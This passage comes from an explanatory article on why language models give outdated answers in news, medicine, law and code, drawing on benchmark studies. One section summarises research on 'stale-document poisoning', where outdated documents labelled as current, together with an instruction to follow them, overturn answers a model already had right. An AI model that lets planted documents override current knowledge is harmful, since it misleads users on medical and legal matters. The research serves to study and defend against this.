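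The models' written reasoning showed little sign of the problem. Li and colleagues checked it for references to anything after the assumed date and found none in more than 98% of it. The three models trained for reasoning made such references slightly less often than the other six, but had a larger gap between the two groups of questions (0.097 against 0.067).

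## Why can a model with web search still give outdated answers?

A model that looks up a fact doesn't need to have learned it, so web search removes much of the problem. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of open questions correctly. With search, Luna and six open-weight model set-ups got 86–95% right, not counting questions they declined to answer.

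One of those facts is the name of PayPal's chief executive. The answer used to be Alex Chriss, but Enrique Lores took over on 1 March 2026. Suppose a user asks "Who is the CEO of PayPal?" on 8 August 2026, and the model's training data ended before the change. To reach the right answer, the system has to:

1. Decide to search.
2. Find a page that names Lores.
3. Read the relevant part of it.
4. Give "Lores" from the page more weight than "Chriss" from training.

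The process can go wrong in three main ways:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| No search | The model answers "Chriss" from its weights |
| An old page | The search finds an article from Chriss's time, and the model repeats it |
| Current evidence discounted | A page in the context names Lores, but the model still answers "Chriss" |

Both failures give the user the same wrong name, but they need different remedies. Searching more often can fix only the first, and it may cause more of the second.

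### When the model does not search

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Wired magazine asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers.

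Wired's article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude first replied, "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025." It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events in four paragraphs, with a link after nearly every sentence.

ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and added that Maduro was still in power. In extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT suggested that the user had seen "sensational headlines" or social media misinformation, or had mistaken sanctions and criminal charges for military action. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

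ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024 and Claude's reliable knowledge ended in January 2025, so neither model could have learned about the raid from training. Claude's first reply was wrong too, and it reached the right answer only by searching.

Commentators disagreed about the cause. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus confirms that Google's chatbot also answered correctly, but he blames the technology itself, because language models are "inevitably stuck in the past". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagrees in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the training cutoff was probably not the real limit.

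These explanations are compatible. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no correct answer in its weights, and the missing search explains why it didn't get one from the web. Neither establishes why its answer later changed. Marcus got a correct answer within a couple of hours and assumed that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand, but ChatGPT may have run a web search the next time.

Searches cost money and delay the reply, so companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need a search. They don't disclose how the routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged one question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computing power on the answer. Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with old training data. The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise search as the feature that keeps answers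 current, and users can't see when it is off.

How often models search differs widely between products. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly, but chose "not enough information" for 90 of the news questions it didn't search for.

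Differences in instructions may explain part of this. The researchers told most of the models to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction because of a coding error. However, Grok received it and still searched often.

The wording of a question matters as well. The researchers scored each model's search decisions on the news questions with

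score = (A − U) / N,

where N is the number of questions and A is the number for which the model searched and answered correctly. U is the number for which it didn't search and either failed to give the right answer or gave it for the wrong reason. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83–0.85 when the question contained a temporal cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but 0.57–0.58 when it didn't. Neither the PayPal question nor the one about Maduro contains such a cue.

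Questions about changed facts may be even harder than the news questions, most of which were about details the models had never learned, such as which precious metal fell in price in New Delhi on a particular day. A model without an answer may search or decline to respond, but it already has a fluent answer to the PayPal question.

How often models search the web varies by model and has changed over time. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), GPT searched for 14% of 1,000 user prompts, while Claude searched for 83% of the same prompts. In real conversations, the share of prompts that led to a search rose steadily. In *Look It Up* (2025), four models failed to search for 6–12% of the questions that needed it.

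Searching every time also has drawbacks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but worse at declining to answer those that don't. A developer therefore needs a way to decide when the model should search, using either the wording of the question or a probe of the model's hidden states.

### Did chatbots improve after January 2026?

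Later tests are inconclusive because they mix outdated answers with other kinds of misinformation and none repeats an earlier test on the same questions.

Outdated answers were easy to find before the Maduro case. In an early 2025 BBC test reported by the technology news site DIGIT, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office. When the consumer organisation Which? asked about money, Copilot and Google's AI summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a user to a pensions service that no longer existed.

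In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was about to check. It found 39 major errors in the first five months, but most involved images and videos. Several models said a fake picture of a broken aircraft window was real. Four models mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one from May 2026. They treated old footage as new, which is the opposite of giving an outdated answer.

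One of Grok's errors does look outdated. It said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, which was true until January 2026. Grok said this while correcting a different mistake, after Full Fact had published an article on the subject.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps. Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and said that when it retested the claims on its own website, Gemini consistently debunked them.

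For the benchmark reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria, including whether they were up to date. Many answers to the 22 questions in the first report were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

In 2026, Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, ran a much larger test with 3,136 prompts and four chatbots (*Introducing NewsBench*). *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports factual errors in answers to 44% of prompts about breaking news and 26% of "evergreen" prompts. The higher rate for breaking news is consistent with chatbots having trouble keeping up with events, but the figures include every kind of factual error, not just outdated answers.

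In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a model's answers are up to date, because a model that rejects any surprising claim will do well on false stories but may also reject real news.

### When the search finds an old page

Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether the statement "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" was accurate. The model searched PayPal's website once, with Chriss's name in the query, and opened none of the 18 results. It then wrongly replied that the statement was accurate and cited an old article on the company's site.

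A query that contains the old name is likely to favour pages from that person's time in the role. Luna's answer matched the article it cited but was false in August 2026. A reader who follows the link will find an official source that supports the answer, and software that checks only whether answers match their citations will accept it too.

Models often rely on snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows under each result. The researchers gave all seven set-ups the same saved search results, which always included a page with the current answer. Depending on the model, 3% to 76% of searches ended without the model opening any page. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For the open-weight models on sports questions, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%.

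Opening the page doesn't help if the page itself is old. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated documents, found that adding old passages to current ones substantially reduced accuracy. Models given only old passages did more harm than models given nothing relevant, because without relevant text they were more likely to express uncertainty. (A benchmark that supplies old passages can push models towards old answers in the same way.)

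Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked whether an outdated document can make a model wrong when it already knows the current answer. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources (87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms). In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to defer to federal agencies on unclear laws. For each reversal, the researchers wrote one short document supporting the old answer and another supporting the new one.

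They first tested 12 models on the medical questions without documents. All did well on changes that were years old, but accuracy on recent changes ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The main experiment then had three steps:

1. Ask a model each question without a document and keep only those it answers correctly.
2. Ask again with the outdated document in the context.
3. Count how many answers are no longer correct.

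The poisoning rate is

P = (right answers that became wrong) / (right answers without a document).

The denominator matters, because it excludes questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. The table gives the rates for four open-weight models:

| | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
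| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but with them it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine.

In the test behind these figures, the prompt labeled the old document "most current" and instructed the model to follow it over its prior knowledge, so a model that gave the old answer was following instructions. With a neutral heading and no instruction, the poisoning rate on medical questions was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding only the instruction raised the rates to 66% and 75%. A company that tells its chatbot to answer strictly from supplied documents may create similar conditions.

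The models were just as ready to follow current documents. Llama 3.1 70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly by itself and all 87 with the current document. With the outdated document, only six of the 64 right answers survived. Suppose a system supplies one document per question, and a share q of these documents is outdated. If the model also stays wrong on the other 23 questions when the document is old, the expected number of right answers is

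87(1 − q) + 6q.

This falls below 64 when q exceeds about 28%, so under these instructions, retrieval helps the model only if fewer than about three in ten documents are out of date.

### When the model discounts current evidence

Suppose a search for PayPal's chief executive returns a page naming Lores, but the model still answers "Chriss". Its answer is neither faithful to the page nor factual.

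This mismatch was common among the outdated answers in the study by Walters and colleagues. When they asked models to give a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers. Comparing each answer with its cited page would therefore have caught most of these errors. On the live web, current pages may be harder to find, so more outdated answers could cite an old page that supports them.

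A model may cite a page it never opened, so an answer that contradicts its cited page doesn't prove that the model discounted what the page said. To distinguish between failing to read a page and discounting it, the researchers tested about 50 claims about which club a footballer plays for. In one version, the model had to find the player's Wikipedia page among the search results, while in the other the page was already in the prompt.

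| Accepted the outdated claim | Had to find the page | Page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures, and giving it the page fixed all of them. Qwen3 8B still accepted the old club in eight cases when given the correct page.

The researchers then used the logit lens, a method that converts the hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, to compare how the models ranked the old and new answers. One prompt stated that Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United but also included his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona. In the failed cases for Qwen3 8B, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the final layers. The same pattern appeared in gpt-oss-20b, while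 in Gemma the old club rose in the ranking first and stayed ahead.

The page evidently affected the calculation even when it didn't change the answer. However, the prompt itself stated the old club, so the context supported the old answer, and the weights may have too. The researchers also observed the ranking without intervening in it, so the experiment doesn't show what caused the reversal.

A model with web search may give outdated answers partly because the question comes before the long pages it opens. In a task where models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the full prompt after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures.

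The discounting was cruder in the Maduro case. The user said in the question that the capture had happened, and ChatGPT treated this as a mistake. A later blog post, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, describes a similar conversation in which ChatGPT eventually accepted that Sanae Takaichi had come to power in Japan but not that Maduro had fallen. Gemini's reasoning about "satire", described earlier, shows that a model can doubt genuine reports even after it finds them.

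### Should a model trust its memory or the document?

A model that always follows its context will repeat the errors of old documents, while one that always follows its weights will reject real news. The PayPal question shows why neither rule works:

| Answer in the weights | Answer on the page | Follow the page | Follow the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chriss | Lores | Right | Wrong |
| Lores | Chriss | Wrong | Right |

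In both rows, the model has two names for the same job, and the conflict alone doesn't show which is newer.

The training cutoff settles part of the problem. A model whose data ended in September 2024 will have no record of an event in January 2026, whether or not the event took place:

P(no record | it happened) ≈ P(no record | it did not happen) ≈ 1.

The lack of a record is therefore not evidence that the event didn't happen. ChatGPT could have replied that it didn't know, but nothing in its weights justified denying the event.

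A model still needs to check several reliable sources before accepting or rejecting a surprising claim, because even a real event can have fake evidence. Maduro's capture was real, but the fact-checking site PolitiFact found AI-generated images of it circulating alongside genuine photographs.

For outdated documents, an obvious solution is to show the model the relevant dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which an official source stated when the old advice or rule stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document twice, once with a date on which it was still valid and once with a later date. They then compared how often the model chose the old answer:

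gap = (share of old answers while valid) − (share of old answers afterwards).

A gap of 1 means the model always switched at the right time, and a gap of 0 means the date made no overall difference. Two other versions of the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Gap | Dates only | Plus end of validity, in a sentence | Plus end of validity, in a table |
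|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched correctly in only six or seven of the 50 cases when given dates alone, but in 47 to 50 when given an explicit end date. Activation patching supported this result. When the researchers copied the hidden states for the question's date from one prompt to the other, the models' preference moved strongly towards the answer for the copied date. Copying the states around the document's own date had almost no effect.

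The poor results with dates alone are partly due to missing information. A document from 2015 may still be valid in 2026, while one from last month may already be obsolete, so the model can't tell from the dates whether a rule still applies unless it has learned when the rule changed. Once the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates, and the researchers found that it did so partly with the same components it uses to compare ordinary numbers. The experiment therefore shows that large models can use an expiry date they are given, but it doesn't show that they can work one out themselves.

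Recognising an old document isn't always enough either. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Models sometimes labelled a document as superseded or uncertain and still followed it when answering the question.

To resolve the conflict, a retrieval system needs to know when a document's claim began to apply, when it stopped, and which document replaced it. For a question about time t, it can then use only documents for which

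start ≤ t < end.

On 8 August 2026, this rule would exclude the old PayPal article and keep one that names Lores. For a question about who ran PayPal in 2025, it would do the opposite. A system that deleted old pages or always preferred the newest would get the question about 2025 wrong.

Law has the most developed records of this kind, because courts often need the version of a statute that was in force on a past date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on 312 questions about statutes that had changed. Even leading models often applied the recent version of a provision when the facts of the case fell under an earlier one. Restricting the search to texts that applied on the relevant date was the most effective remedy.

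Simpler records can also help. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a dated list of which document replaced which, and counts a document as out of date if its replacement took effect on or before the date in question. Ahmed and colleagues used a program to rank search results by relevance, date and signs that a newer document had replaced them. This ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6–10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

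Someone still has to keep these records up to date. Whoever wrote an article about Chriss could not have known when it would become obsolete, so that date has to come from a later source. Automating the work is difficult even in law. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a study in which language models updated statutes by following the instructions in amending laws. The models got 50% of single amendments exactly right, but only 21% of chains of amendments.

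## What happens when medical or software knowledge goes out of date?

Medical and software knowledge goes out of date less clearly than the name of a prime minister, which becomes wrong on a known day when a new one takes office. A research review may find weaker evidence for a treatment than doctors had assumed, a medical society may redefine a disease, and a software function may keep working for years after programmers should have stopped using it. The right answer may depend on when a doctor treated a patient, or on which version of a program the user has installed.

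### Medical reviews that changed their conclusions

In a systematic review, researchers gather and weigh the available studies on one question. Vladika and colleagues built a dataset of 16,501 questions from reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 by Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews as new evidence appears. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objectives into a question and to label the review's conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

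Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and its conclusion changed for 512 of them. The researchers checked the labels for these 512 by hand. They then asked eight models to choose one of the three labels for each question, without giving the models any documents or a date.

One question is whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies. The 2014 Cochrane review strongly supported giving probiotics. The 2023 update rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials, so the label changed from "supported" to "not enough information". Mistral 24B, released in January 2025, answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review. The model reported a real review accurately, but a doctor reading the answer would not learn that Cochrane had since become less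 certain.

The table shows how often six of the models gave the outdated label, along with their F1 scores. These scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when a model uses each label correctly and finds all the questions that label applies to.

| | Gave the outdated label | Score against outdated labels | Score against latest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
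| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

The other two models had extra training on biomedical papers, and each gave the outdated label for about 37% of the questions.

These figures are weak evidence for Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. With three labels to choose from, random guessing would match the outdated label a third of the time. Six models scored higher against the outdated labels than the latest ones, but Llama and OLMo did the opposite.

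A model's general tendency to answer "not enough information" could also produce such gaps. That was the outdated label for 237 questions but the latest label for only 160, so a program that always gave that answer would score 5.2 points higher against the outdated labels. One that always answered "supported" would score 4.8 points higher against the latest labels. Neither program would use any medical knowledge, yet only Llama's gap is larger than these.

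The full dataset provides better evidence that models know older medicine best. Five models' average score was lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any year before. All five models' training data ran to 2023, so their cutoffs can't explain a decline that began so early. One possible reason is the pattern described earlier in OLMo's training data, which mention older reviews more often than newer ones. But the scores may also have fallen because questions based on newer reviews are harder.

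### What a guideline said in a given year

A doctor sometimes needs the older answer. Anyone reviewing a diagnosis from 2022, for example, has to know how doctors defined the disease that year. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know these older answers. They used TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that medical organisations had revised. Each question describes a case and names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". To test historical knowledge, the researchers changed only the year in the question.

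In one question, a 45-year-old Korean woman asks whether she meets the criteria for obesity. Her body mass index (BMI) is 24.2 and her waist is 87 cm. She also has a fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range.

| Guideline named in the question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, 2022 | Not obese, because her BMI is below 25 |
| Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, 2024 | Obese, because her waist measurement confirms excess body fat and she has related illnesses |

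GPT-5 correctly answered 79.7% of questions about current guidance but only 37.7% of those about historical guidance. GPT-4.1 answered 78.1% and 27.4% correctly, respectively. Across all the models, accuracy on historical guidance was 25–54% of accuracy on current guidance (47% for GPT-5). Connecting the models to medical search tools usually helped only a little. GPT-5 gained the most, reaching 51.9% on historical guidance.

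Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older guidance during training. But a model that retained both guidelines would do just as badly if its answers didn't depend on the year, because it would choose the same option each time, which would be right for 2024 and wrong for 2022. GPT-5's answers did depend partly on the year. It chose the older recommendation for about 15% of the current questions and about 38% of the historical ones, although the two figures come from different runs of the test.

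The researchers also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations for each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would switch from the old to the new in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no clear pattern. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, agreed with both recommendations for every year in 53% of cases. The test was small (the percentages fit a sample of 55) and very strict, since a model had to endorse the older recommendation even for years before anyone had issued it.

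### Can old knowledge persist and still be hard to recall?

The two medical studies seem to disagree, since one reports that outdated knowledge persists and the other that models recall older knowledge poorly. Both could be true of a model that has learned two recommendations without learning when each applied. The older recommendation is more strongly encoded in the weights on some topics, and the newer one on others. If the date a user asks about has little influence on the answer, the model will sometimes give the old recommendation to someone who wants the current one, or the new recommendation to someone asking about the past.

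The form of the questions also matters. Both studies tested GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation:

| | Review questions | Guideline questions |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the question | None | A year |
| Choices | Three labels | Four recommendations and "I don't know" |
| GPT-4o chose the outdated answer | 39% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B chose the outdated answer | 35% | 24% |

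The figures in the second column are for questions about the current guideline. Part of the difference comes from the number of choices, since a random guess would pick the outdated answer 33% of the time in one test and 20% in the other. GPT-4o also chose "I don't know" for 37% of the guideline questions.

The guideline questions may also contain clues. The Korean case mentions a large waist, a fatty liver and high blood sugar, which all point to the 2024 definition. A model could choose that answer because it sounds like better medicine, without knowing either guideline. The probiotics question has no such clue. A fair test of the date's effect would ask the same model the same question with and without a year, which neither study did.

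Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on current guidance was lower when the guideline was more recent. It fell gradually over the years, with no sharp drop at each model's cutoff. Scores on Cochrane reviews fell in a similar way.

### Old laws for old events

Research on law gives better evidence about whether models have forgotten older rules or just fail to apply them. Courts usually decide a dispute under the law that was in force when the events took place. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in 2021, so a court hearing a case in 2023 about a 2016 loan guarantee may have to apply one of the statutes it replaced.

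Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. In half of them the court had applied the Civil Code, and in the other half an earlier statute. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims for samples of these cases, and had to name the provisions that applied and the version of each. The score for a case was

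score = (provisions named in the right version) / (all provisions named by the court or the model).

All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Depending on the model, 69–94% of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed.

However, the models could recognise the old law. They correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88–100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about when each law applies. Recognising a provision is easier than recalling it, so these tests don't prove that the models could recall every rule they needed.

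The models did better on old-law cases when they were reminded to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applied retroactively, without being told which version to choose. GPT-5.4's score rose from 24% to 42% at its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from about 14% to nearly 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from about 2% to 10–13%. For at least some models, then, much of the problem was that they didn't check the dates unless told to. The same may be true in medicine, but Guan and colleagues didn't separately test whether the models could recognise the older guidelines.

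*Asking For An Old Friend*, the study of German statutes mentioned earlier, tested for errors in both directions. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because German law has accepted email for this purpose since 1 January 2025. Before then, the tenant had to object in writing, and email did not count. On questions about changes after its cutoff, ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for applying the right version of the law only 14% of the time when it worked from its weights alone.

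In another question, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but a rule that took effect that August would have made it lawful. ChatGPT-5.2 got full marks for the version of the law on 35% of such questions. Both models reached the right outcome more often (40% and 50%), but many questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have helped.

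The German results don't show the strong preference for new law that appeared in China. Models did slightly better on more recent cases, but the difference was statistically significant only when the models searched the web. The researchers suspect that search engines favour the current version of a statute.

Models can make mistakes about court rulings even when they have the relevant text. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gave models long court opinions and asked which earlier cases each opinion overruled. Some models named a case that the opinion merely mentioned, or found only one of several overruled cases.

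### Functions that programmers should stop using

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. When a library's maintainers want to retire a function, they first deprecate it, which means they announce that programmers should no longer use it and usually name a replacement. The old function often keeps working for several versions before they remove it.

PyTorch, a popular library for machine learning, has twice replaced its function for solving least-squares problems (finding the values that best fit a set of data):

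| PyTorch version | Recommended function |
|---|---|
| Before 1.2 | `torch.gels` |
| 1.2 to 1.8 | `torch.lstsq` |
| 1.9 (June 2021) onwards | `torch.linalg.lstsq` |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, tested whether models use deprecated functions when completing code. They collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries, and found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the line containing the function and asked seven models to write what came next. Between 77% and 91% of the completions used neither function, so the researchers calculated

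deprecated rate = (completions with the old function) / (completions with the old or new function).

| Deprecated rate | After older code | After newer code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 90% | 11% | 34% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 87% | 12% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 18% | 37% |

The models mostly followed the style of the code they were given. If the rest of the file came from a time when programmers used `torch.lstsq`, the models usually wrote `torch.lstsq` too, so the new line matched the file but was just as outdated.

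The overall rate depends on the mix of code in the test, which included about twice as many newer pieces as older ones. With equal numbers of each, CodeLlama's rate would be about 47% instead of 34%. A programmer who maintains an old project would see a much higher rate than one who starts a new project.

The rate also varied by library. It was generally below about 20% for NumPy but 50–70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues found that models had more trouble when the maintainers had moved a function to another part of the library, because the code around the old and new versions looks much the same. The replacements were about twice as common as the deprecated functions in the public code the researchers collected. If the training data were similar, the models can't have used the old functions just because those functions appeared more often overall.

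These models are now several generations old. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up, also used older or small models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, so neither study shows how often today's leading models use deprecated functions. The follow-up covered 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and told the models about each one. With a short description of the change, 75% of the models' code at least tried to use the updated function, and 43% of that code ran. When the prompt also included the function's full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66%. Incorrect parameters were the most common reason the code failed to run, and some models called functions that had never existed, so many failures were not due to outdated answers.

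### When the newest function is the wrong one

For software, the installed version plays the part that the date plays for other facts. If v is a version, the correct answer can be written as a(f, v):

a(least-squares function, PyTorch 1.8) = `torch.lstsq`

a(least-squares function, PyTorch 1.9) = `torch.linalg.lstsq`

Companies often keep old versions of software because an upgrade might break other parts of a program. A developer using PyTorch 1.8 who asks for a least-squares function still needs the older one, because the newest isn't in that version and calling it will fail. One code sample that Wang and colleagues collected avoids this error by checking for PyTorch 1.9 or later before calling the new function.

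An Android app may need both the old and new versions of a function, because its users have different versions of Android. Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, examined 4,336 cases in which developers had replaced a deprecated Android function or setting. Developers often made the app check the phone's Android version, then call the new function on newer versions and the old one on older versions. A model that removed every deprecated function would break such an app for some of its users. For about 14% of the 1,000 deprecated items they examined, Android's documentation recommended no replacement.

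*GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code that works with a specified, often older, version of a Python library, and runs the code they produce. Ashik and colleagues report that even the best models it tested succeeded 48–51% of the time.

### What running the code can reveal

Outdated knowledge is easier to detect in software than in medicine or law. If a model uses a function that the installed version doesn't contain, the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. The programmer can see that something is wrong without knowing the right answer, and an AI coding tool that runs its own code can read the error and try again. A doctor has no equally quick way to find out that a recommendation is out of date.

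However, running the code won't reveal that a function is deprecated if it still works. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 deprecated items in 33 libraries and ran an example of each in successive versions. After the maintainers announced the deprecation, 68.6% of the examples still ran. Some kept working even after the maintainers had deleted the original code, because the library redirected the old name to something else.

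*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored models on updating code to work with a different set of library versions. With one method, 80% of the answers passed when deprecated functions were allowed, but only 50% passed when they were not. The 30% that passed only when deprecated functions were allowed would have looked correct to anyone who just ran them, but would stop working when the maintainers removed those functions.

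A test result also applies only to the computer that ran the code. A coding tool may test its work with the latest version of a library while the customer's server has an older one, so the code passes the test but fails on the server.

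## Can a model's confidence reveal that its answer is outdated?

Running a program can expose some outdated code, but a question such as "Who coaches the team?" has no equivalent test, so developers often use the model's confidence instead. Their software accepts an answer if the model gives one name a high probability or repeats the same name each time it is asked. If the model spreads its probability over many names, the software can warn the user or search the web. This method catches many invented answers, but it can miss outdated ones because a model can be as confident about the previous coach as about the current one.

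### How the usual checks work

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts methods for estimating a model's uncertainty into five families by what they use: token probabilities, hidden states, agreement between repeated answers, a number the model gives for its own uncertainty, or hedges such as "probably".

Entropy is a common way to summarise token probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of answer i, then

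H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The table applies entropy to the football team example. The 71% and 29% come from the earlier calculation, and the other probabilities are invented.

| What the corpus contained | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| B as coach, and nothing about C | B 99%, one other name 1% | 0.06 |
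| Both coaches, with more pages about B | B 71%, C 29% | 0.60 |
| Almost nothing about the team | Ten names, 10% each | 2.30 |

A check that flags any entropy above 1 would catch the guess among ten names but accept "B" in the other two cases. Entropy gives the least warning when the corpus ended before C's appointment, because all the recent training text named B.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a version of entropy that ignores differences in wording. They ask a model the same question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy across the groups. They evaluated this method with AUROC, which here is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1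 is perfect.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. But if a model gives the same outdated answer all ten times, the answers form a single group and the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because of its training data.

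A method called P(True) shows the model its own answer next to some alternatives and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". The method averaged 0.70 in the same tests. When an answer is outdated, the weights that favour "B" will probably also favour "True".

Other checks use a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's hidden states. A developer can train a probe on the hidden states behind right and wrong answers, hoping it will learn to detect truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject.

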